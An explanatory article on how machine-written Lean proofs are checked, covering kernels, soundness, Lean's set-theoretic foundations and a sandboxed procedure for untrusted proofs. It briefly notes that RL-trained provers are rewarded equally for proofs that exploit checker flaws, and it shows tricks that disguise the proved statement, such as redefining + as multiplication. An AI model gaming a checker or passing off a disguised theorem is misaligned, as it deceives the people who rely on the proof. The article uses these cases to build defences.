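# Checking machine-generated formal proofs, and checking what their statements mean

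## Formal statements, formal proofs and the programs that check them

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Examples include Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean reference manual, his original aim was a small logical core that outsiders could reimplement, with a great deal of automation around it.

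Mathematicians turned to such tools partly because referees could not always verify a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculation, and after years of review the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it. Hales set out to have a computer check it instead, which took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof script, as The Indian Express reported in October 2026. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument. In November 2026 a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, at roughly 17 million lines, more than any human can digest, as the Hindustan Times noted in *Why mathematicians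 must rely on machines to check new results*.

Nobody reads these proofs, so a program checks them instead. A formal statement is a claim written in the proof assistant's language, where every symbol is either defined or primitive. A formal proof is an object that a program can check step by step against fixed rules. The program that checks it is called the kernel, or proof checker, and returns only "accepted" or "rejected".

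### One theorem, from typed text to checked term

Take the claim that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. Lean has to have the natural numbers and addition first, and Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, builds them more or less like this:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat

def add (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  match b with
  | .zero   => a
  | .succ k => .succ (add a k)

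theorem add_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

A natural number is either zero or the successor of a natural number. Addition has two cases, depending on its second argument. Adding zero to a gives a, and adding the successor of k to a gives the successor of a + k. Two further declarations, called instances, tie the sign `+` to `add` and the numeral `0` to `zero`. In the last line, the statement is the text between the name and `:=`, and the proof is the single word `rfl`, for reflexivity.

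This text is too terse for the kernel. It leaves out which equality and which addition the author has in mind, and `rfl` does not mention what is equal to what. The elaborator, a much larger program, fills in all of that. It also rewrites `add`, because the kernel's language has no pattern matching and no recursive definitions, only a primitive called a recursor that comes with each such type. As the developers point out in Lean's reference manual, the rewriting doubles as a proof that the function always terminates. Leaving aside some bookkeeping, the elaborator's output for the theorem is a pair:

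- the statement `∀ n : Nat, Eq (add n zero) n`
- the proof term `fun (n : Nat) => Eq.refl n`

In Lean every object has a type (3 has the type `Nat`), and a proposition is itself a type, whose members are its proofs. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of a claim about every n is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of the claim for that n. The smallest example in the Lean textbook is "p implies that q implies p", whose proof takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the first. This correspondence is called Curry–Howard, or propositions as types. For readers who find it strange, the textbook also explains it as simply a coding trick, in which each false proposition is represented by an empty type and each true one by a type with a single member, so exhibiting a member shows that the proposition is true.

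Checking a proof therefore becomes checking a type. The term `fun (n : Nat) => Eq.refl n` takes a number n and returns `Eq.refl n`, which has type `n = n`. The theorem's declared type is written differently, as `n + 0 = n`, so the kernel has to compute `n + 0`. It unfolds the definition of `add`, finds that the second argument is zero, applies the clause for zero and gets n. The two types now agree, and the kernel accepts the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernels, identifies this comparison between the term's inferred type and the declared type as the step that decides whether a proof is correct. The remaining checks on a theorem are routine, such as checking that its name is new and that its declared type contains no unbound variables.

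The reversed equation, 0 + n = n, can't be proved by `rfl`, because `add` is defined by cases on its second argument, and for an arbitrary n there is no way to tell which case applies. The proof needs induction, so its term uses the recursor of `Nat`, which takes a proof for zero and a function from a proof for n to a proof for n + 1, and returns a proof for every number. In ordinary arithmetic, n + 0 = n and 0 + n = n hardly seem different. Formal statements are sensitive to how their definitions are written, and this affects more than the length of proofs.

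### Why finding is hard and checking is mechanical

The textbook goes on to prove that m + n = n + m by induction on n. The proof gets stuck because it needs a fact that the original statement doesn't mention, that the successor of (n + m) equals (the successor of n) + m. The author has to notice that this fact is missing, state it as a lemma and prove it by a separate induction. Research mathematics consists of a very large number of such choices, and there is no fixed list of options at each point for which lemma to prove, which intermediate claim to make or which object to offer as an example.

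A finished proof term records every choice, so the kernel makes none. The elaborator has already done even the unification, which means working out what the blanks in an expression must stand for. Checking is mechanical but not always quick. According to the reference manual, Lean's type checker can be made to run forever, though as far as the developers know this has only happened with code crafted to provoke it. Proof terms stay manageable in size because they cite earlier results by name instead of copying their proofs. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* credit this sharing with making a library of 283,000 theorems feasible. Most Lean proofs rest on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that volunteers and researchers maintain. It provides ready-made definitions of, for example, the real numbers and the prime numbers.

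Authors seldom write terms by hand. They write tactics, commands such as `induction` or `simp` (for "simplify"), each of which runs a program that tries to construct part of the term. Tactics can be complicated and can contain bugs, but this does not affect the validity of the proof, because a tactic must produce a term in the kernel's language, and the kernel checks that term regardless of its origin. Under what the computer scientist Adam Chlipala calls the de Bruijn criterion, a complicated search may produce the proof as long as a small checker can check the result.

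A language model can replace a tactic or the human author, and the kernel checks its output in the same way. If the model writes nonsense, the kernel rejects it, and only some computing time is lost. You can rely on a proof it wrote once the kernel has accepted it, without understanding the model or trusting the company that trained it.

This has two limits. First, Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them, so a hostile file might tamper with the surrounding software. A cautious user therefore exports the finished term and checks it elsewhere. The second, more basic limit is that the elaborator produces the formal statement as well as the proof term, and the kernel cannot check whether that statement means what its author intended. The small kernel therefore removes the need to trust whoever supplied the proof, but not whoever supplied the statement.

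### How language models supply proofs and statements

In the older method, the model writes a proof one tactic at a time. Lean displays the current goal, the model proposes a tactic, and Lean either rejects it with an error message or replaces the goal with new ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain. For 0 + n = n, the tactic `induction` leaves two goals, one for zero and one for successors. *LeanDojo-v2* (2026), a toolkit for training such provers, treats this process as search in a graph, with goals as nodes and tactics as edges. A program can explore the graph depth-first or with the kind of tree search used in game-playing systems. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early prover of this type, which solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems.

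In whole-proof generation, the model writes the entire proof in one pass, and Lean accepts or rejects it. The model can try many times. *OProver* (2026) places DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 in this line of work. Its developers trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on large quantities of synthetic theorems and proofs.

More recently, developers have given general-purpose models access to Lean so that they can work somewhat as a person would, compiling, reading the errors, looking up lemmas and revising. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives as examples Ax-Prover and Numina-Lean-Agent, which equips Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Lean tools. In practice, systems combine methods. The prover in *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) searches tactic by tactic, but when Lean rejects a step, a second model immediately tries to repair it. Repair takes time that could be used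 for further attempts, so it helps most when the budget for attempts is small. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system that works with whole proofs. It keeps the best candidate so far, revises it in response to compiler errors, and uses a pairwise comparison to decide whether the revision replaces it.

Mistral's free model Leanstral 1.5 solves all of the miniF2F benchmark and 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, but only 34% of FATE-X, a set of doctoral-level algebra problems. These are Mistral's own figures, reported by The Decoder in *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*.

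Provers trained by reinforcement learning typically get a reward when their completed proof is accepted, so a proof that exploits a flaw in the checking gets the same reward as a valid one. This may be why the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to deceive.

Provers need formal statements to work on, and people write those slowly. Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements or proofs. Monitor's *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze* describes how Google DeepMind had its language model Gemini translate theorems and proofs into Lean to train its prover AlphaProof. A mistranslated statement does limited harm in training, since the prover can still practise on it. It does more harm when the formal version is meant to verify a published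 result. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred AI-generated manuscripts. By the company's count, 719 main results remained after it withdrew three papers, and 300 of them have Lean formalizations.

A model receives a sentence of mathematics and writes a Lean statement, and Lean checks whether the statement compiles, meaning that all its names exist and all its types fit together. Suppose someone asks for a formal version of "zero plus any number is that number" and the model returns n + 0 = n. This compiles, and a prover proves it in one word, but it is the wrong theorem. The correct statement is 0 + n = n, and no part of the process detects the error because none compares the Lean statement with the English sentence.

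### Five questions

Several questions remain after Lean accepts a machine-written proof. Lean's developers insist on separating whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The first of these divides further, making five questions in all. Software helps with the first four to varying degrees, and least with the fifth.

1. **Is the proof a proof of the statement asked for?** A file of millions of lines may contain a theorem with the right name and a subtly different content. If someone trustworthy has written the intended statement down separately, a program can compare the two exactly. Lean's public Lean AI formalization leaderboard runs such a comparison on every submitted solution.

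2. **Which axioms does it use?** An axiom is a statement accepted without proof, and any author can declare one. The textbook declares an axiom that gives `False` a proof, and then derives 1 = 0 from it without any complaint from the kernel. The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem depends on. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A proof with a hole in it shows up as a dependence on `sorryAx`. The listing is automatic, but if something unfamiliar appears in it, a person has to decide whether to believe it.

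3. **Is the checker right?** A kernel is a program, and programs have bugs. Lean's official kernel is in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself, so a user can run several on the same proof. An error then gets through only if all of them share it.

4. **Is the logic sound?** A flawless checker for bad rules would faithfully accept bad proofs. Here the help comes from a mathematical theorem about the rules, which people can in turn check by machine, but only relative to some other theory, usually set theory, that they already accept.

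5. **Does the statement mean what its author meant?** Lean's developers advise anyone in doubt to examine the statement and every definition that it refers to. The need for this arises even with n + 0 = n. Suppose that the file had defined `add a b` as simply a, ignoring b altogether. The theorem would look the same and `rfl` would still prove it, with no axioms, in every correct kernel and in a sound logic. But `+` would no longer be addition, and a reader would find that out only by looking up the definition and comparing it with what they already know about adding numbers.

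## What an accepted proof guarantees

If a correct kernel accepts a proof, the proof follows the rules of the kernel's logic. This alone doesn't show that the theorem is true, because the rules only determine which strings of symbols may follow from which others. To connect proof with truth, logicians need a definition of truth for formal statements, and most use the one Alfred Tarski developed in the 1930s.

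### Truth in an interpretation

Tarski's definition is easiest to state for first-order logic, a language with variables, relation symbols, the connectives "not", "and" and "implies", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". An interpretation consists of a nonempty collection of objects, called the domain, and a relation on that domain for each relation symbol. Every statement is then true or false in the interpretation, by clauses that follow the way the statement is built:

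- `R a b` is true if the interpretation's relation for `R` holds between the objects that `a` and `b` stand for.
- "Not A" is true if A is false, and "A and B" is true if A and B both are.
- "A implies B" is true unless A is true and B is false.
- "For all x, A" is true if A is true whichever object in the domain x stands for, and "there exists x such that A" is true if A is true for at least one.

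Under these clauses, a statement about `R` has no truth value until someone picks a domain and a relation. The clauses also let us define soundness, a property that a good set of rules should have. A logic is sound if, whenever its rules derive a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes the premises true. The usual rules of first-order logic are sound, a result called the soundness theorem.

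The proof is an induction on the length of the derivation. The shortest derivations cite a premise, and any interpretation that makes the premises true makes that premise true. For a longer derivation, we assume the claim holds for all shorter ones and look at the last rule used. There are about a dozen rules, and each needs a short argument.

The rule for proving an implication allows an author to conclude "A implies B" from the premises alone after deriving B from the premises and an extra assumption A. Let M be any interpretation that makes the premises true. If A is false in M, then "A implies B" is true in M by the clause for "implies". If A is true in M, then M makes both the premises and A true. The derivation of B from them is shorter than the whole derivation, so by the induction hypothesis B is true in M, and therefore "A implies B" is too. The conclusion is true in M in both cases,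 so the rule is safe.

The rule for "for all" lets an author conclude "for all x, A" from A, provided that x does not occur free in the premises used to derive A. Without this condition, the premise "x = 0" would yield "for all x, x = 0". In the whole numbers, with x standing for 0, that premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the induction in the soundness proof fails at this rule. Writing out a soundness proof therefore tests the rules, since the case for a faulty rule cannot be proved.

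### One derivation and several readings

Suppose that a relation `R` is transitive (if `R x y` and `R y z`, then `R x z`) and irreflexive (`R x x` never holds). It follows that `R` is asymmetric: if `R x y`, then not `R y x`. To see this, suppose that `R x y` and `R y x` both hold. Transitivity, applied to x, y and x again, gives `R x x`, which irreflexivity excludes. In Lean the proof term is one line long:

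```
theorem asymm_of_trans_irrefl {α : Type} (R : α → α → Prop)
    (trans  : ∀ x y z, R x y → R y z → R x z)
    (irrefl : ∀ x, ¬ R x x) :
    ∀ x y, R x y → ¬ R y x :=
  fun x y hxy hyx => irrefl x (trans x y x hxy hyx)
```

The names `hxy` and `hyx` stand for proofs of `R x y` and `R y x`. The term feeds them to `trans`, gets a proof of `R x x`, and hands this to `irrefl`, which produces the contradiction. Here are four ways to read `R`:

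| Reading of `R x y` | Domain | Irreflexive | Transitive | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is less than y | the integers | true | true | true |
| x is a proper subset of y | sets of integers | true | true | true |
| x differs from y | {1, 2} | true | false | false |
| x is one more than y | the integers | true | false | true |

On {1, 2}, 1 differs from 2 and 2 differs from 1, so "differs from" is not asymmetric. It is not transitive either, because 1 does not differ from 1. The soundness theorem guarantees a true conclusion only when all the premises are true, so this is not a counterexample to it. In the last row, a premise is false but the conclusion is true, so the conclusion can be true or false when a premise is false.

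The derivation is the same in every row. The file doesn't record which reading the author intended, and the kernel checks the proof the same way for all of them. An accepted proof therefore guarantees only that the conclusion holds under every reading that makes the premises true. Someone still has to establish that a particular reading makes them true.

Lean can do part of that job when the interpretation of `R` is itself a Lean definition. For example, to apply the theorem to "differs from" on a two-element type, a user must supply a proof that this relation is transitive, and no such proof exists. If a reader takes `R x y` to mean "team x has beaten team y this season", that interpretation isn't written in Lean, so only someone who knows football can tell that transitivity fails.

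### Lean's interpretation in sets

Lean's logic is richer than first-order logic. Its statements are types and its proofs are members of those types, so it needs its own interpretation and soundness theorem. The intended interpretation uses sets and goes back to Benjamin Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997), which translated a close relative of Lean's type theory into set theory and set theory into type theory. Mario Carneiro worked out the model for Lean itself in his 2019 master's thesis.

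In the model, each type stands for a set and each term for a member of that set. The type of functions from A to B stands for the set of all functions from A's set to B's set. Propositions are treated more crudely, because `Prop`, the type of all propositions, stands for a set of just two truth values, the empty set for "false" and a one-member set {•} for "true". Every proof stands for the same object •. An implication then stands for {•} unless its first part stands for {•} and its second part for the empty set, which is Tarski's clause again. Lee and Werner (2011), in *Proof-irrelevant model of CC with predicative induction and judgmental equality*, describe their version of this kind of model as a higher-order generalization of the truth table.

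By Lean's soundness theorem, if the rules give a term e the type A, then the object that e stands for belongs to the set that A stands for. The proof is again an induction over the rules. The simplest interesting case is applying a function. If f has type A → B and a has type A, the rules give the term f a the type B. By the induction hypothesis, f stands for a function from A's set to B's set and a stands for a member of A's set, so applying the function to that member gives a member of B's set. When A and B are propositions, this is the step from "A implies B" and "A" to "B".

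The kernel also treats some expressions as interchangeable, as it did when it computed `n + 0` and got `n`. The second half of the theorem is that expressions the rules treat as interchangeable must stand for the same object.

If Lean's rules allow a proof of a proposition, then the proposition's set has a member. The set is therefore {•}, and the proposition is true in the model. `False` stands for the empty set, so it has no proof, which means that Lean's rules are consistent.

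Truth here means that the formal statement is true under the definitions it uses. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino work this out for arithmetic and find that the model interprets Lean's natural numbers as a copy of the ordinary ones, with ordinary addition and multiplication. This holds because Lean's definitions are correct. With the faulty `add` that ignores its second argument, `n + 0 = n` would still be true in the model.

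#### How much set theory the model needs

The usual foundation of mathematics is ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Lean's model needs somewhat more because Lean has universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. Every type in Lean has a type, so `Nat` belongs to `Type 0`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. Lean has no type of all types because such a type would lead to a contradiction. In the model, each of these universes has to be a set so large that the usual ways of building sets from its members always produce another member.

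An inaccessible cardinal supplies such a set. It is an uncountable size that can't be reached from smaller sizes by taking power sets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. If κ is inaccessible, the sets that appear before stage κ of the set-theoretic hierarchy form a set, V_κ, that satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. By Gödel's second theorem, discussed below, ZFC therefore cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, unless ZFC is inconsistent. Set theorists regard inaccessibles as the mildest of the large cardinals, but assuming that one exists still strengthens ZFC.

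Werner matched the number of universes in type theory with the number of inaccessible cardinals in set theory and found that the two hierarchies interleave. Lean as a whole corresponds to ZFC plus a separate axiom for each whole number n that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. A single Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessibles are enough for any one theorem.

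### What the three standard axioms add

Carneiro's model covers Lean with its three standard axioms, and all three are true in it.

`propext` (propositional extensionality) is the axiom that two propositions that imply each other are equal. Without it, Lean can prove "p if and only if q" but cannot always replace p by q inside a larger expression. Mathlib defines a set of numbers as a function from numbers to propositions, so proving that two sets with the same members are equal requires `propext`. The axiom holds in the model because there are only two truth values and equivalent propositions have the same one.

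`Quot.sound` concerns quotients, which treat members of a type as equal when a given relation connects them. Lean's primitives provide a quotient type, a map into it and a way of defining functions on it. The axiom adds that the map sends related members to equal results. Mathlib constructs the real numbers as a quotient of sequences of rationals, and the axiom is needed to prove that the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, ... and the constant sequence 1, 1, 1, ... give the same real number. Lean also uses `Quot.sound` to prove that two functions are equal if they agree on every argument. In the model, a quotient is a set of equivalence classes.

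`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member of that type. Together with the other two axioms, it implies the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false. For it to hold in the model, the set theory needs the axiom of choice, which supplies a function that picks a member from every nonempty set in a universe.

Choice also affects Lean's strength. In Lean one can define a type of well-founded trees, where each tree represents the set whose members are represented by its branches. Even without choice, these trees satisfy Zermelo's older and weaker axioms for sets. The difficulty is Replacement, the axiom that turns Zermelo's system into Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF, which is ZFC without choice). Replacement says that if a relation pairs each member of a set with exactly one object, those objects form a set. Building that set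 as a tree requires a function that lists the objects, but in Lean a proof that exactly one suitable object exists does not give a way to obtain that object. `Classical.choice` does, and with it a version of Lean with n + 2 universes can represent ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals.

*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean can prove ZF consistent without choice, using only `Prop`, two further universes, and excluded middle as the sole assumption. This is a surprising result, since one would naturally expect Lean without choice to be much weaker than ZF. Lean's rules normally prevent proofs from influencing data, but they allow a proof that a relation is well founded to be used in a recursion that outputs data. Carneiro uses such a recursion to compute ordinals that he has specified only by a proposition. Either the hierarchy of trees satisfies Replacement or one of its levels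 is already a model of ZF, so ZF has a model in both cases. The formal proof is about 2,000 lines long and depends on none of Lean's three axioms, because excluded middle appears in the theorem as an explicit hypothesis.

### Why consistency is not enough

Much of the literature on Lean's foundations describes Lean and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals as equiconsistent, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other. This gives some assurance, but it doesn't guarantee that theorems proved in Lean are true, because a consistent theory can prove false statements about whole numbers.

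The standard example relies on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Derivations in T are finite strings of symbols, so one can encode them as numbers and write a sentence of arithmetic, Con(T), which means that no number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 from T. Gödel proved that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

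If T is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "T is inconsistent", that is, not-Con(T). If the enlarged theory led to a contradiction, T would refute not-Con(T) and so prove Con(T), which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the enlarged theory proves that some number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1 from T, and no such number exists. A kernel for this theory with no bugs would accept the proof, and no one would ever find a contradiction. Like every consistent first-order theory, the enlarged theory has interpretations, but their "numbers" include extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

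For some theorems, though, Lean's consistency is enough to guarantee that a proved statement is true. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If the theorem were false, four such numbers would satisfy the equation, and Lean could prove that by calculation. If Lean had also proved the theorem, it would be inconsistent. The same argument works for any claim that every number passes a test that a program can carry out, and mathematicians have shown that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to such a claim.

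The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. If it is false, there is a last pair, but no finite calculation shows that it is the last one. Lean could therefore, in principle, be consistent and still prove the conjecture even if it is false.

### The theorems that Lean shares with set theory

Bresolin and Mamino (2026) start from this example. They imagine a mathematician who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals and has a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The mathematician can conclude from equiconsistency that Lean is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino ask whether it also follows that the conjecture is true.

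Bresolin and Mamino answer yes, based on a finer comparison. They consider statements of second-order arithmetic, which can quantify over numbers and sets of numbers, and Lean proves any such statement if and only if ZFC with inaccessibles does. The two systems use different languages, so the comparison requires a fixed translation into each. Bresolin and Mamino insist on the translations that mathematicians would actually use. The numbers become the finite ordinals in set theory and the type `Nat` in Lean, where translating is little more than copying the formula. An artificial translation could give a different result, because Lean can construct a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds, and the finite ordinals of that model do not behave like `Nat`.

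To get from set theory to Lean, they use the type of trees from Werner's construction. If ZFC with n inaccessibles proves the statement, then Lean proves that the statement holds among the trees. They then match each member of `Nat` with a finite ordinal among the trees, and each set of numbers with a tree that represents it, and show that the matching preserves addition and multiplication. Induction on the formula's structure then shows that the statement holds among the trees exactly when it holds of `Nat`.

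The other direction uses Carneiro's model. If the statement has a proof in Lean, then by the soundness theorem, • is in the set that the statement stands for. Because the model's natural numbers are a copy of the finite ordinals, • is in that set only if the set-theoretic version of the statement is true. The whole argument takes place within ZFC with finitely many inaccessible cardinals.

Their paper describes the set theory as ZFC plus "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals", which is too strong for the theorem if taken as a single axiom. With infinitely many inaccessibles, one can build the model for all of Lean's universes at once and so prove that Lean is consistent. Lean's consistency is a statement about whole numbers that Lean cannot prove if it is consistent, so the two theories would not prove the same statements about whole numbers. The result does hold if the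 single axiom is replaced by a separate axiom for each n that there are at least n inaccessibles, and their proof only ever uses finitely many.

Second-order arithmetic covers a lot of mathematics, including statements about real numbers and, with some coding, about continuous functions. It cannot express statements about arbitrary functions from the reals to the reals. Logicians had informally worked out much the same argument a little earlier in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*, a discussion that Jason Rute opened in December 2025. James Hanson argued there that the agreement should extend much further, to any structure that set theory can define and characterize uniquely.

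Hanson also pointed out that the agreement does not cover theorems whose statement mentions `Classical.choice`, though the proof may use it freely. The axiom does not determine which member of a type it returns, so different choice functions give different interpretations, and such a statement might be true in some and false in others. A statement can involve choice by accident. Another participant, Mirek Olšák, gave the example of `limUnder`, Mathlib's operation for taking limits, which uses choice to supply a dummy value.

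### Which of this a machine has checked

Only one direction of Bresolin and Mamino's theorem is formalized, the passage from set theory to Lean. Their imagined mathematician relies on the passage from Lean to set theory, which exists only on paper. It rests on Carneiro's model, and nobody had formalized the soundness proof for that model by January 2026, according to the announcement of a talk on *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026).

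The paper proof also describes a slightly different system from the one people now use, because Carneiro's 2019 thesis was about Lean 3. Lean 4's kernel has new features, including direct support for nested inductive types and a rule that a record is interchangeable with the record rebuilt from its fields. In *Lean4Lean*, his project to formalize Lean's theory within Lean, Carneiro says that the 2019 proof no longer applies directly because of these changes, although a 2023 dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of them. Carneiro believes that the rule about records is harmless.

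While formalizing the thesis, he also found a mistake in it. He had claimed to prove that every term has essentially only one type. In the proof, he sorted typing derivations into numbered levels and assumed that substituting a term of level j into one of level i gives a result at the larger of the two levels, but the result may be as high as i + j. He has downgraded the theorem to a conjecture, which he still thinks is true. Soundness does not depend on it, because the model can be built without it, but the correctness proof for his type checker needs some form of it.

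Confidence in Lean's logic therefore rests on a few dozen pages that specialists have read, and the proof of one side result in those pages turned out to be faulty. None of this gives much reason to think that the logic is unsound, but for now other proof assistants are a better choice for a reader who wants a machine-checked foundation. *HOL in HOL* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs of soundness and consistency for higher-order logic, the simpler system behind Isabelle/HOL. For Rocq, formerly called Coq, *Sets in Coq, Coq in Sets* gives machine-checked soundness proofs for models of its core calculus, including extensions with infinitely many universes and with the natural numbers.

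### What a system cannot prove about itself

If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove its own soundness. A proof that everything Lean proves is true would also show that Lean never proves `False`, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof within Lean.

Lean cannot in general prove even the more modest claim "if Lean proves φ, then φ" for a given statement φ, although this sounds like the least one should expect from a system worth trusting. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory T of the kind Gödel considered proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ itself.

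Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and consider the theory T + not-φ. This theory proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would hold. That is equivalent to the consistency of T + not-φ, so T + not-φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T + not-φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

For example, if the twin prime conjecture has no proof in Lean, then Lean also cannot prove the statement "if the twin prime conjecture has a proof in Lean, then it is true." A mathematician who reasons "Lean accepted it, so it holds" is therefore using a principle that Lean does not contain.

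The principle has to come from a stronger theory. ZFC with the single added axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals proves that Lean is sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness, and proving that requires a still stronger theory. For each n, Lean can prove the consistency of its fragment that uses only the first n universes, because it can build a model of that fragment in a higher universe. But it cannot prove the general statement that all these fragments are consistent. That would imply Lean's own consistency, because any contradiction in Lean would already occur in one of the fragments.

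Gödel's theorem also rules out some constructions. Lean needs only two universes and excluded middle to prove that ZF is consistent, so Carneiro concludes that nobody can build a model of even this small part of Lean within ZF, unless ZF is inconsistent. Neither theorem prevents Lean from proving that a checking program follows Lean's rules, since that claim is about the program and leaves open whether the rules are sound.

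A proof of Lean's soundness within Lean would have been poor evidence in any case. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a doubter would learn nothing from such a proof. A relative proof is more useful because it connects rules few people have studied closely with a theory that set theorists have examined for about a century. Someone who believes that ZFC with inaccessible cardinals proves only true statements about whole numbers has a reason to believe the same of Lean. Readers who doubt the inaccessible cardinals can ask how many universes the proof of a particular theorem really uses.

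## Checking that the proof is of the statement asked for

Even if the logic is sound and the kernel is correct, someone who receives a Lean file still has to find out which theorem the kernel accepted. Reading the statement in the file or on the screen is not a reliable way to do this.

### A true theorem that reads as a false one

In May 2025 Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, posted an example that amounts to these two lines (Rute 2025, *A better Lean checker*).

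```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

The first line declares an instance that makes `+` on the natural numbers mean multiplication. Lean prefers the most recent instance, so the elaborator reads `1 + 0` in the second line as 1 × 0, which is 0, and `rfl` proves the theorem. The library's own instance has the similar name `instAddNat`. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the statement a reader expects and the statement in the file are:

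- expected: `Eq (Add.add instAddNat 1 0) 0`
- proved: `Eq (Add.add instNatAdd 1 0) 0`

Lean's printer hides instances, so it displays both as `1 + 0 = 0`. The file builds without errors, and the commands `#check` and `#print` show the misleading text. The axiom listing and the rechecking tool lean4checker find nothing wrong either, because the kernel has correctly accepted a proof of a true statement about multiplication.

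Redefining notation has the same effect. Another Lean user wrote a file in which `Real.sqrt` stands for the function that returns its input unchanged, so `2 = Real.sqrt 2` has a one-word proof.

Robert Pollack drew attention to this kind of problem in the 1990s, in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. People believe the formula they read, so the program that displays it has to be correct, as well as the one that checks the proof. Freek Wiedijk later turned this into a test, which he called Pollack-consistency. Roughly, a proof assistant passes if it can read back any formula it has printed and get the same formula. Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants of the time failed.

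The printed statement passes this test inside Rute's file, because `+` still means multiplication there. In a file that imports Rute's, the local instance is no longer active. Lean still prints `foo` as `1 + 0 = 0`, but that text, typed back in, is now the false claim about addition, and Lean rejects `foo` as a proof of it. This suggests that people can catch such mismatches by stating the theorem themselves, somewhere the submitter can't influence, and checking whether Lean accepts the submitted proof for that statement.

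### The procedure

Lean's manual recommends a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from an untrusted source. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built it to judge AI entries in a series of mathematics competitions. The *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the tool's steps and assumptions. Someone using other tools would follow the steps in the same order.

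1. Write the target statement in a separate file, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof would go. The file should import only trusted material, such as Mathlib. Do this before compiling anything from the submitter, because code that runs during compilation could alter the target. The submission then has no influence on what `+` means in the target. You still have to trust your own statement, and also any precompiled copy of Mathlib that you download.

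2. Build the submission in isolation. Comparator uses a sandbox in which the build can read the disk but can write to little besides the project's build directory. This stops a hostile file from rewriting the target or tampering with the Lean installation. It leaves the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware to be trusted. The sandbox is not a formality: Comparator's instructions include an extra setting to guard against a known hole in the one it uses.

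3. Export the result as inert data. Lean keeps compiled material in `.olean` files, which it maps straight into memory, so a crafted file can attack any program that opens it. A separate program, lean4export, writes the declarations out as a plain list, and after that nothing from the submitter runs. A faulty export of the submission does little harm, since the data must still match the target and satisfy the kernel. A faulty export of the target would matter more.

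4. Compare the proved statement with the target, along with every definition that the statement uses, every definition that those use, and so on. Suppose that the target asks for a prime number n with `IsBig n`, and defines `IsBig n` as n > 1000. A submission could define `IsBig n` as `True`. The two statements would be identical, since each contains only the name `IsBig`, and only the comparison of definitions would reveal the change. Definitions that occur only inside the proof don't have to match anything. This step relies on the comparing program.

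5. List the axioms. The tool follows the proof through everything that it cites and rejects it if it finds an axiom that isn't on a permitted list, normally Lean's three standard ones. This excludes unfinished proofs and invented axioms, and leaves the permitted axioms themselves to be trusted.

6. Replay the proof. The kernel receives the exported declarations and checks each one from scratch, and Comparator can also pass them to nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Replaying catches declarations that a program slipped into Lean's records without showing them to the kernel. It leaves the kernels and the logic to be trusted.

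Leaving the replay until last mainly saves time, because a submission has to pass every step and the replay can be slow for a large project. Separating the submitter's code from the kernel has already proved useful. In July 2026 the developers fixed a kernel bug that a malicious program could exploit only from within the same process. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, states that the bug did not affect checking with Comparator.

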